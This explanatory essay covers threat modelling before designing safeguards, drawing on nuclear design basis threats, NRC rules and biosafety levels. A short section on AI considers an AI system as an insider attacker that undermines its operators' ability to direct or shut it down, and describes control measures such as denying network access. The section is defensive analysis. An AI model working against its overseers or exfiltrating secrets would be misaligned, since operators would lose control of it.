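# Specifying the threat before building AI safeguards

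## What does it mean to specify a threat before building a safeguard?

Threat modelling is the practice of writing down, before anyone designs safeguards, what needs protecting, who might attack it, what they want and what they can do. The resulting document is called a threat model. Software engineers have used structured versions of the method for more than 25 years, according to *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025). Other fields do something similar. Nuclear operators design against a design basis threat, which is an official description of an attacker, and biological laboratories choose a containment level, which is a fixed package of equipment and working rules, to suit the hazard of the work. In each case the aim is to decide how much protection is enough, which nobody can judge from the safeguards alone.

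An asset is the thing worth protecting. An attacker is any person, organisation or AI system that might try to harm it, and an insider is an attacker who can misuse legitimate access. A safeguard is any technical, physical or organisational measure meant to prevent a stated harm, so a lock and a rule that two people must sign a request are both safeguards.

Two more terms are specific to AI. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run it. The research organisation RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, because a thief gets the product of the money, data and computing that went into training and can use it with almost no restraint. Control measures are safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system works against its operators.

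### Why "secure" needs an attacker

Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that how secure a product is depends on what "secure" means, and that several customers would probably each mean something different by it. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026), a theoretical paper on how programs release secret information, shows that a defence is only ever correct relative to a threat model, because any system can withstand an adversary who does nothing and sees nothing, while no system can withstand an omnipotent one. Every real claim of security lies somewhere between these extremes, and it can't be tested until someone writes down which adversary the system is meant to withstand.

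The logic behind this also explains why protection tends to grow. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) defines Y as the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome. A system that fails was outside Y, but one that has not failed may still fail later, so nobody can observe that a system belongs to Y. To refute the claim that a measure X is necessary for security, a critic would have to identify a system that belongs to Y and lacks X. Since this is impossible, no evidence can refute the claim that X is necessary, whereas one successful attack refutes the claim that X is sufficient. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not prove the password safe, and it will not persuade anyone who believes a longer one was necessary.

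Naming an attacker makes part of the problem testable. "This system meets these goals against this attacker" is a claim that someone can check and find false. But Herley adds a complication. A successful attack will expose a mistaken belief about what the attacker *cannot* do. Nothing will expose a mistaken belief about what the attacker *can* do, because a designer who credits burglars with a skill they lack just builds a thicker door, and the door holds. Mistakes of the second sort pile up as overspecification, meaning more protection than the stated threat and consequences justify. (Even the first half may be optimistic for AI. Herley assumes that defenders recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and someone who copies a file leaves the original where it was.)

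Machine-learning researchers had the same problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Most published defences were quickly shown to be wrong, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) blames much of this on poor evaluation. The paper argues that without a threat model, a defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model itself. Researchers in that field usually set a numerical bound on the attacker. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker may use only those x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures distance and ε is the limit. Robustness is then measured by the worst error that any permitted x′ can cause, averaged over inputs. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the bound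 matches real attackers poorly, but the definition gives people who disagree about a defence the same quantity to argue about.

Researchers still often fail to specify the threat. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, studied defences meant to stop rivals from training a cheap imitation of a model on its answers. Earlier papers had tested these defences against one simple attacker that they never spelled out. When Libon and colleagues varied the assumed attacker for one of the defences, the verdict on it changed. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of schemes that derive secret keys from biological sources, examined 24 security claims from 12 studies. It rated 14 unsupported and the other 10 partially supported, and a missing attacker model was one of the recurring reasons.

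### What a usable specification contains

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for authors of internet standards, defines a threat model by the capabilities an attacker is assumed to be able to use against a resource. A designer deciding how much of a safeguard to build needs somewhat more than that.

A threat specification lists the asset and the harm separately, because one asset can be harmed in several ways. Someone might read a weights file, alter it or make it unavailable, and each harm calls for different safeguards. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) divides even reading into four grades, from inspecting the whole asset to observing only whether and how often it is used. A developer worried about theft cares far more about the first grade than the last.

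Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) gives an example of a threat model for an AI product. Private Processing lets an AI model summarise a user's encrypted messages on Meta's servers without Meta being able to read them. The threat model lists the messages as the main asset and the supporting hardware, software and keys as secondary ones. It names three kinds of attacker: insiders with access to the infrastructure, outside suppliers with access to parts of it, and malicious users who target other users.

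A designer has to know what the attackers are like as well as who they are. Their aims matter because they determine when the attackers give up. Bellovin (2014) places attackers on a grid with skill on one axis and focus on the other. Novices who will take any victim can do damage, but ordinary care is generally enough to stop them. A focused attacker wants one particular target and will not switch to another.

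An attacker's capabilities include money, staff, tools and knowledge. Kerckhoffs's principle, a firm convention, holds that the designer should assume the attacker knows how the safeguards work and lacks only the secret keys. MIT's course notes *What is security?* justify this on practical grounds, since details of a design leak easily and replacing a key is much less work than replacing the whole system. A description of the attacker should also cover access and patience. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) records an attacker's position (outsider, legitimate user with limited rights, or someone upstream in the supply chain) and persistence (one attempt or a sustained campaign), along with knowledge and goal.

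Specifying a threat includes writing down what the attacker cannot do, which is easy to forget. In *FAPI 2.0 Attacker Model*, a standard for software interfaces in high-risk uses, Fett (2025) gives one attacker control of the entire network but states that this attacker cannot break encryption without the keys. An earlier version of the model also included attackers whose abilities contradicted its security goals. One goal is that nobody can access another user's data, but an attacker who can read the server's replies has by definition already accessed that data. No design could stop such an attacker, so the drafters removed the contradictory ones, and a formal proof of security covers those that remain.

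Rescorla and Korver treat excluding some attackers as half the purpose of specifying a threat, because nearly every system would fall to someone sufficiently dedicated and resourceful. Readers need to be able to see these exclusions. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) sets a demanding standard for this: anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to tell from a short section of the system's documentation whether the designers meant to cover it.

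The last entry is the confidence required over a stated period, such as "at most one chance in twenty that this attacker gets a copy within three years." A designer can work towards that target. By Herley's argument, a prediction with no time limit, such as "someone will steal this file," can't be refuted however long the file goes unstolen. Nobody can measure such probabilities well when attacks are rare and attackers are secretive, so in practice the figure mostly reflects how much doubt the owner will accept.

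### One file and three attackers

Suppose a company keeps a trained model as a single file on a server in its own data centre and wants to prevent anyone from obtaining a complete copy without permission.

A curious employee has a badge, a login and some free time, but no special skill, and will stop if the attempt seems likely to get him fired. A criminal group works from outside, has good tools and wants money, so it drops any target that would cost more to rob than the file would sell for. A state intelligence service wants this file in particular. It can wait for years, recruit someone on the staff, and tamper with equipment before delivery.

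Disk encryption is widely considered sensible, so it is a good measure to test against all three. In *Encryption At Rest*, Willison summarises an engineer's view that it protects a powered-down disk from someone with physical access and does little else. Wesemann (2015), in *Encryption of "data at rest" in servers*, likewise finds it useful when a thief steals the server but not much use against an intruder who has administrator rights over the network. It adds nothing against the employee, who is not going to steal a server. Firewalls have similar limits. Rescorla and Korver describe a common filter against forged network addresses that gives no protection once the attacker is inside. The other judgements in this table are illustrative, but they follow from the descriptions in the same way.

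| Measure | Curious employee | Criminal group | State intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the few staff who need the file can open it | Enough in most cases | Useful, since fewer accounts are worth stealing | Useful, but those few staff become targets |
| Firewall and prompt software updates | Adds nothing; he is already inside | The main defence | Raises the cost, insufficient alone |
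| Disk encryption | Adds nothing | Matters only if the group steals hardware | Matters only if the service steals hardware |
| Two people must approve any copy | Adds little to the first measure | Useful, since one stolen account no longer suffices | Essential, since one recruit no longer suffices |
| Checks on suppliers and delivered hardware | Adds nothing | Adds little | Essential |

The company can stop the employee simply by changing the file's permissions. To stop the state service, it needs every safeguard in the table, and even those may fail. Copes argues in *Threat-model encrypted data* that each layer of encryption keeps out a different attacker and none keeps out all of them. Protection therefore can't be measured on a single scale. A company could double its spending on firewalls and be no safer from its own staff. The table's attackers can overlap, though. A state service may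 well recruit the curious employee, so a company planning against the service also has to plan for an employee with expert help and a stronger motive.

### A checklist, maximal caution or a stated threat

The company could have chosen its safeguards without specifying a threat. Many organisations use a checklist of good practice, which is quick and cheap, draws on other people's experience, and is generally enough against Bellovin's novices. Designers can install the listed measures and testers can confirm that they are present, but this doesn't show whether the measures would stop anyone. A checklist also lacks priorities. Herley cites a survey of 231 computer security experts who differed greatly over which advice to users mattered most. He also calculates the burden of treating every item as compulsory. Using a separate strong password is sensible advice for any one account, but following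 it for 100 accounts means memorising 4,525 random bits, about as hard as learning the first 1,362 decimal places of π. The Shostack + Friends Blog compares systems built this way to stone soup, where everyone adds something to the pot and the result may be good but is unplanned.

Maximal caution is the policy of protecting against the strongest attacker imaginable, whatever the evidence about likely ones. It is defensible when a single loss would be irreversible and little is known about the attackers, but it gives designers no way to decide when a safeguard is strong enough. *The Internet Threat Model* warns that designers who decline to exclude any threat typically end in "complete deadlock" as they try to counter all of them. Maximal caution also makes test results hard to interpret. Some imaginable attacker always succeeds, so a failed test reveals little about the design, and a passed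 test shows only that the tester didn't think of an attack that would work.

Stating the threat lets a designer judge when to stop adding protections and which ones to remove. Kohnfelder and Shostack note that a firm building on someone else's component can safely drop duplicate protections once it has read which threats the component already handles. Without that information, it has to keep them all. Stating the threat also establishes which attacks count when the defence is tested. If a designer claims that a defence withstands alterations up to a certain size, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack using some other kind of alteration is useful research but does not break the defence. The tester should try everything within the stated limits, including attacks designed specifically for that defence.

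Meta's stated goal for its messaging system was that nobody, including Meta, could read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm's auditors examined the system before launch and found several flaws that violated this goal, all of which Meta then fixed. A vaguer goal would have left room to argue about whether these were flaws.

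A threat specification can be wrong. An attacker may do something the document rules out, and the safeguard can then fail even though it meets its specification. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, offers what it calls a conditional framework. It describes roughly what protection is required if the owner wants to keep a given secret from a given class of attacker, but the owner must decide which attacker to plan for.

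### Two AI problems

AI developers have to make that judgement for two problems, which involve very different attackers. The first is weight theft, which the example of the file on the server illustrates on a small scale. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report that its chief executive wrote with RAND, identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. A theft would be hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the risks spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. That passage is about deliberate release, but the same applies to a stolen copy that leaks further.

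In the second problem, the attacker is the AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work, and a system with that job has an insider's access from the start, so it does not have to break in.

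Control measures start from the possibility that nobody can establish whether the system is trustworthy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasons that it is an open-ended question whether a model's weights hide a malicious policy, but conventional software can decide whether the model has permission for a particular operation, as an ordinary security decision. For example, even a thoroughly compromised model cannot send a secret over the network if it has no network connection.

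The specification is harder to write for an AI attacker than for a thief, because the AI's aims are uncertain and its capabilities change with each new model. But unlike a bank facing a thief, the developer can test the attacker before giving it any access.

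## How does nuclear security turn a threat into a design?

A nuclear regulator can't test its attackers in advance, and attacks on nuclear sites are rare, so it has to piece together a description of the attacker from intelligence, police work and judgement. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out a procedure for this. The procedure isn't binding, but most of the agency's member states draw on guidance from the same series in their own regulations.

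The procedure produces a design basis threat, which describes the outsiders and insiders who might attempt theft or sabotage. Evaluators later judge the finished protection against this description.

### The national threat assessment

The work begins with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, customs officers and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about people who might attack nuclear sites or materials. They describe motives, intentions and capabilities but leave out specific attack scenarios, which depend on the site and come later.

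The IAEA advises against relying on a single source and asks agencies to state how confident they are in the information they supply. Because nuclear cases are few, it suggests using threats to other critical infrastructure as possible analogues. A credible capability counts even if no attacker has demonstrated it yet, because a system designed only for known threats may fail against later ones.

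For each attacker, the assessors consider at least 20 kinds of attribute. These include motive, persistence and willingness to die, as well as the number of people and their weapons, explosives, tools and vehicles. They also consider planning ability, engineering and computer skills, knowledge of the site, funding, local sympathisers, and how many insiders might help and whether those insiders would use violence. The IAEA accepts that assessors will lack data on some of these attributes.

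### Five tasks

The assessment covers every credible attacker, including many whom no single operator should have to plan for. Officials turn it into a design basis threat in five tasks: they screen the attackers, collate their attributes, adjust the result for policy, tailor it to the site and finalise it.

Officials screen threats by first identifying the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences, then asking which attackers could carry out such an attack. They may exclude anyone who lacks the capability, but they must ignore existing defences when they judge this. Suppose officials leave truck bombs out of the threat document because a site already has a vehicle barrier strong enough to stop one. The operator, working from that document, would then have no reason to keep paying for the barrier. The IAEA gives this as its reason for the rule, which it describes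 as deliberately conservative.

Officials next ask whether the capable attackers would want to attack. They may exclude one who appears to have neither motive nor intention, but the IAEA urges caution about excluding a highly capable attacker for that reason alone. This caution seems sensible because a group can change or hide its aims more easily than it can acquire explosives training. Officials should consider how strong the evidence of motive is and whether the apparent motive fits the harm an attack would do. They also record the reason for every exclusion and reconsider the exclusion if new information undermines that reason.

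Officials then sort the remaining attackers into types, such as criminals or extremists, and combine the attributes of each type into one description. The IAEA asks for a combination that could realistically occur in one attacker and rules out simply taking the highest value of every attribute. For example, one criminal group might have twenty members and little skill, another might have three members including an excellent engineer, and a third might have a friend on the night shift. Taking the highest values would produce twenty excellent engineers with a friend on the night shift, and no such group exists. A site designed to stop them would be overspecified and, by Herley's argument, experience would never reveal the mistake.

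The rule still allows for severe threats, as long as their attributes plausibly go together. Insiders can work with outsiders, and attackers can combine a computer attack with an armed one, so the IAEA wants planners to consider both possibilities.

Adjusting for policy is the least technical of the tasks. Officials may raise the assumed capabilities because the intelligence is thin, because the threat may grow, or because they think it prudent to include an attribute they know almost nothing about. They may also weigh the cost of protection against its benefit to society, and compare that cost with the cost of protecting explosives, chemicals or biological agents that could do similar harm. The IAEA expects conservatism to raise the assumed threat, while cost-benefit considerations may lower it. Officials also consider public confidence, the concerns of neighbouring countries, and where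 the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins.

A design basis threat is partly a political decision. Suppose the intelligence supports an attacking group of six. Officials raise this to nine because they distrust the data, then settle on eight after considering the cost. Eight is a reasonable planning figure, but an engineer would be wrong to treat it as an intelligence estimate. Making the adjustment a separate task lets people see how much of the final figure came from evidence.

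Tailoring fits the threat to a particular facility or activity. Officials look at the location, how easy the site is to reach, its design, its working practices and any local threats. For a shipment, they consider the route and the mode of transport. Finally, other agencies and affected parties comment on the draft, and one designated authority decides what goes into it. Operators can use this stage, and earlier ones, to report what defending against a proposed threat would cost them. They know those costs better than anyone, but they have an interest in having the draft describe a weaker attacker.

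### The model threat table

The IAEA includes a model design basis threat as an appendix. It is a blank form with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. These are some of its entries.

| Part of the form | Attribute | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Theft; sabotage | Yes or no for each |
| Common attributes | Number of attackers | A number |
| | Funding | Low or high |
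| | Insider support | Active or passive; violent or non-violent |
| | Tactics | Stealth, force or both |
| Physical attributes | Willingness to kill; willingness to die | Yes or no for each |
| | Route | Air, road, rail, water or underground |
| | Tools | Power tools, hand tools or whatever is on site |
| Computer attributes | Software | Standard tools, malware or tools the attackers write themselves |
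| | Influence over the supply chain | Yes or no |
| | Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks |

Each answer affects the design. If the attackers may come by water, a riverside plant needs a barrier on that side. If they are willing to die, the prospect of capture will not deter them. Guards have more time to stop theft than sabotage, because thieves must get out with the material, whereas saboteurs only need to reach the equipment and damage it.

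The form has no default values, so two governments could follow the IAEA's procedure faithfully and complete the form very differently. The procedure gives them a disciplined way to reach an answer, but the quality of that answer still depends on the available intelligence and the people judging it.

### Who designs the safeguards

Under performance-based regulation, the operator works out how to stop the attacker that the government has described. The regulator gives the operator the design basis threat and the result that the protection must achieve. The operator then develops attack scenarios for its own site, designs safeguards that defeat them and submits a security plan, which the regulator evaluates.

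Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator does this work itself. It starts from a representative threat statement, which officials develop much like a design basis threat, but less rigorously and without tailoring it to a site. The regulator works out scenarios for a whole category of material or facility, chooses the safeguards and issues them as requirements. Operators carry these out without seeing the threat information behind them.

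A prescriptive rule might specify the thickness of a door, while a performance-based rule would require the operator to stop the attacker before they reach the material. The operator could meet the second rule with a thicker door, an earlier alarm or faster guards. According to the IAEA, the performance-based approach uses resources more efficiently, suits unusual sites better and gives greater assurance that the protection is sufficient. This approach also requires more skill and money from both the regulator and the operator, since the operator must be able to analyse an attack and the regulator to spot a bad analysis.

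Prescriptive rules look much like the checklists in the previous section, except that somebody did specify a threat. The operator can't see that threat and so can't tell which requirements are duplicates.

The potential harm largely determines which approach to use. The IAEA recommends that governments consider a design basis threat for theft of the most sensitive category of nuclear material and for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences. Prescriptive rules suit targets where an attack would do less harm, such as many radioactive sources. Even there, the IAEA suggests considering a design basis threat if the assessment finds an attacker with a known intention to act, a highly capable attacker whose intentions are unknown, or too much uncertainty to judge. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to analyse the threat more closely, but not necessarily to add protection. Governments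 can also combine the two approaches, as the United States does.

### Detection, delay and response

An operator working under performance-based rules needs a way to tell whether a design is good enough. The IAEA asks for attack scenarios that specify the attacker's likely routes, the time needed to get through each barrier and the probability that sensors detect the attempt. These depend on the attacker as well as the site, because a barrier that delays someone with hand tools for ten minutes may delay someone with power tools for only two.

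A standard calculation combines them. Barriers only buy time, and the time is useless unless somebody has raised the alarm. An alarm is equally useless if the attacker finishes before the guards arrive. The designer therefore looks for the points on the route where detection would still leave the guards enough time. If P(I) is the probability that the guards interrupt the attacker in time, and P(N) is the probability that they then defeat the attacker, the effectiveness of the system is

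P(E) = P(I) × P(N).

Suppose a hypothetical storeroom is behind three barriers. An attacker needs 30 seconds to get through the first, 120 for the second and 300 for the third. One sensor has a 0.5 chance of detecting the attacker at the moment they get through the first barrier, and another has a 0.8 chance at the moment they get through the second. The guards arrive 240 seconds after an alarm and have a 0.8 chance of defeating the attacker.

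If the first sensor works, the attacker still has 120 + 300 = 420 seconds of barriers ahead, and the guards arrive with 180 seconds to spare. If only the second sensor works, 300 seconds remain, which is still enough. The guards fail to interrupt the attacker in time only if both sensors miss, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. P(I) is therefore 0.9, and the effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

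Now suppose officials revise the threat and give the attacker a tool that cuts the third barrier's delay to 100 seconds.

| Moment of detection | Time left, original attacker | Time left, attacker with the tool | Time the guards need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier falls | 420 seconds | 220 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Second barrier falls | 300 seconds | 100 seconds | 240 seconds |

The guards now arrive at least 20 seconds late whichever sensor detects the attacker, so P(I) and the system's effectiveness against this attacker are both zero. The sensors and guards are as good as before, and the result changed only because one line of the threat specification did.

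The calculation also shows which improvements would help. Perfect sensors at both barriers would leave the effectiveness at zero, because they would still detect the attacker too late. Guards who arrived 20 seconds sooner would make the first sensor useful again and raise the effectiveness to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A new sensor that detected the attacker before they started on the first barrier would leave 30 + 120 + 100 = 250 seconds, just enough time for the guards to arrive. If that sensor had a 0.9 chance of working, the effectiveness would return to 0.72.

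Against the original attacker, doubling the third barrier's delay to 600 seconds would leave the effectiveness at 0.72, because the guards already arrive in time after either alarm. Training that raised the guards' chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the effectiveness to 0.81. A designer with no attacker in mind could easily have wasted money on the thicker barrier.

In practice, guards do not take exactly 240 seconds every time, so a 10-second margin gives them closer to an even chance of arriving in time. As the margin shrinks, effectiveness would normally fall steeply rather than drop from 0.72 to zero at a precise point. The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but an insider who could switch both off would remove both chances of detection at once. American rules guard against this by requiring that an alarm operator can't deactivate a detection point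 without the knowledge of a colleague in a second alarm station. Since attackers can choose their route, the facility's operator has to repeat the calculation for every credible scenario and pay most attention to the lowest result.

### The American threat rule

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, says its regulations have included design basis threats since 1979. The rule is section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC issued orders requiring more protection, and its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) added generally applicable requirements to the rule.

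eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, gives the text in force in July 2026 under *Purpose and scope*. The text describes two threats, sabotage that would release radiation and theft of large quantities of material usable in weapons. The attackers are almost identical in both. They are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know enough to find the equipment they need. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may use land or water vehicles, and can attack as one group or several. Insiders may help them actively, for example by disabling alarms, or passively by supplying information. The rule also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

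This is the kind of description that the IAEA form would produce, except that the published rule has no numbers. It doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of their bombs, so an outsider can't use it to do the storeroom calculation for a real plant. Such secrecy is normal, and the IAEA advises governments to protect a design basis threat as sensitive information. As a result, the public can see which types of attack the NRC included but can't judge whether it assumed a serious version of them.

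Some exclusions are visible in the American rule, which mentions only land and water vehicles. The IAEA's form has an entry for attackers who arrive by air, and the agency tells governments in its guidance to consider drones and missiles. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, confirms in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones. The American rule is also tailored in a small way, since operators who store spent fuel under one kind of licence do not have to plan for a waterborne bomb.

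### Mock attacks

A calculation like the one for the storeroom is only as accurate as its inputs, and the chance that guards defeat an attacker is especially hard to estimate by analysis alone. American plants test it with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team stages an assault on the plant. The NRC has run such inspections since 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The exercises simulate threats within the plant's design basis threat, so they test the guards against the attacker the plant is supposed to stop.

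Early results were poor. Lyman describes the exercises of the 1990s as a sophisticated version of laser tag, in which mock attackers tried to simulate destroying enough safety equipment to cut off cooling to the reactor core. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of the 57 failed to stop the attackers, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman is a committed critic of the industry, but the counts are striking without his interpretation. All of these plants were licensed, so a licence was weak evidence that a plant's guards could stop an attack. By Lyman's account, the NRC ended the programme in the summer of 1998 under pressure from the industry.

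A single exercise can't establish much. If each one ended in either success or failure, a plant whose true effectiveness was only 0.5 would pass one exercise half the time and two in a row a quarter of the time. Exercises are most informative when someone other than the operator chooses the scenarios and when there are enough of them to separate skill from luck.

The NRC is now reducing its part in security exercises. On April 3, 2026, its commissioners approved an overhaul of security inspections. The NRC says the overhaul keeps the foundational goals while using about half the previous resources. The American Nuclear Society reports that the commission will phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. After that, operators will conduct the exercises, and NRC staff will observe one. The staff had recommended two exercises, with the option of giving the operator a larger role in writing the scenarios.

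### The 2026 proposal

In June 2026, the commission also proposed a broad revision of its security rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) responds to Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump in May 2025, which directs the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The current rules combine a performance requirement, protection against the design basis threat, with many prescriptive details. The proposal would remove many of those details but still require plants to protect against the design basis threat "as stated in § 73.1".

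Some of the changes show why performance-based rules appeal to regulators. Plants must now meet an old standard for outdoor lighting, which made sense when guards relied on their eyes. Modern sensors can detect an intruder in the dark, so the proposal would let operators choose any technology that detects and assesses intruders at all times.

The proposal would also change the rules for guards. Plants must currently have at least ten armed responders, and the proposal would let each operator work out its own minimum. This is sound in principle, since no single number can suit every layout, and a plant that detects intruders early and delays them for longer may need fewer responders. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each member of a shift would take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year, although every plant would still hold at least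 one full exercise annually.

The largest conceptual change involves what the NRC calls achievable target sets. A target set is a combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would lead to a harmful release of radiation. It is achievable if the design basis attacker could disable it and nobody could then prevent the release from exceeding a fixed dose limit. An operator who showed that no achievable target set existed, without counting on guards, alarms or staff to intervene, would be exempt from most of the physical protection rule. Some other requirements, including those on cybersecurity and access, would still apply. A small reactor that could not release much radiation even after a successful attack might therefore need no armed force of its own.

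This strictly applies the idea that protection should follow from the threat and the consequences. It also makes the threat specification far more important, because if officials set the attacker's capabilities too low, an operator could wrongly conclude that its plant has no achievable targets, and the error would remove nearly all of the guard force instead of a few guards. Similarly, the NRC regards sites that store spent fuel away from an operating reactor as lower risks because the fuel sits in robust casks, and the proposal would let more of them adopt rules that do not require protection against the design basis threat.

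The proposal would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the rules on physical protection. The commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. Neither phrase has a number attached, so an operator whose calculation produced 0.72 could not tell whether that was enough. A complete threat specification would include the required confidence, but these rules leave it to the regulator's judgement.

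The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in the NRC's announcement that the old rules "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists. The commission extended the comment period in July. The security rule was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finalised a rule on licensing reactor designs, its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

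Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about how operators' work is checked. Under the IAEA's reasoning, a high-consequence facility should replace a fixed headcount with an analysis of the site, provided that the operator can do the analysis and the regulator can find the mistakes in it. The proposal gives more weight to operators' own figures for detection, delay and response at the same time as the April decision puts operators in charge of the exercises that test those figures. The NRC replies that security forces at existing plants have mature training programmes and have consistently demonstrated their skills, and that it will still inspect the results. That defence can't cover a new reactor whose guards have no record, and the NRC asked the public whether operators of new reactors should get the same reductions in drills and exercises.

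## How do laboratories choose a containment level?

Biological laboratories also have to choose between fixed requirements and an analysis of the particular site, but they usually plan for accidents. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines biosafety as the measures that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. Theft and misuse fall under biosecurity, which has its own risk assessment. A biosafety specialist therefore estimates how likely a microbe is to reach someone and how much harm it would then do, without having to consider intent.

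### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Laboratories use one scale for microbes and another for the places where people work with them. The scale for microbes has four risk groups, also called hazard groups, which Labster's teaching page *Hazard group* defines as follows. Group 1 organisms are unlikely to cause disease. Group 2 organisms can make an exposed person ill but are unlikely to spread to the community. Group 3 organisms cause serious disease and may spread, though a treatment or preventive measure usually exists. Group 4 organisms are the most dangerous, and there is usually no treatment or preventive measure for them.

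Even this scale involves some judgement. Bickell notes in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that some countries put anthrax in group 2 and others in group 3. Regulators consider factors such as the available treatments and whether the microbe already circulates locally, and these vary from place to place.

Laboratories use four containment levels, called biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4). Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table draws on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the current American manual from the biosafety association ABSA International.

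| Level | Work it suits | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Hand-washing, gloves, no food or drink, a safety manual, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme, a ventilated safety cabinet for any procedure that may splash or create an aerosol |
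| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | A cabinet for all work with live material, two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows into the room and not out of it |
| BSL-4 | Microbes that cause frequently fatal disease, can spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment | Full-body suits with their own air supply, airlocks, a sealed inner shell, showers on the way out |

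A laboratory can meet most BSL-2 requirements by buying a biosafety cabinet and changing its rules. BSL-3 also requires changes to the building's doors and ventilation, so choosing it by mistake is expensive and hard to reverse.

Biosafety levels "correlate with but do not equate to" risk groups, according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, so a group 3 microbe does not necessarily need a BSL-3 laboratory. People tend to assume it does because both scales run from one to four. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which makes the same distinction and describes its core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment". According to Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022), a laboratory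 following the manual identifies the hazards of its procedures before it selects a level. The manual is advisory, although CDC recognises that some people treat it as a regulation.

### One virus, two levels

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows why the procedure matters. In March 2020, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) advised using procedures equivalent to BSL-2 for routine diagnostic work, such as testing a patient's sample for the virus's genetic material. It advised a BSL-3 laboratory with inward airflow for growing the virus. Growing the virus, unlike testing for it, produces more live virus, which makes an infection more likely and potentially more severe.

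A rule based only on the virus would have set the wrong level for one of these. Requiring BSL-3 for everything would have limited testing to a few laboratories during a pandemic, and using BSL-2 for everything would have given less protection to the people handling the most virus. The same problem arises with tuberculosis. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* contrasts a sealed culture of the bacterium with a concentrated sample that a technician breaks up with sound waves. The technician is far more likely to inhale the bacterium in the second case.

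US advice on SARS-CoV-2 has since changed. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) recommends at least BSL-2 for growing the virus as well as for diagnostic work. Laboratories that create aerosols, genetically modify the virus or handle large volumes have to consider further measures.

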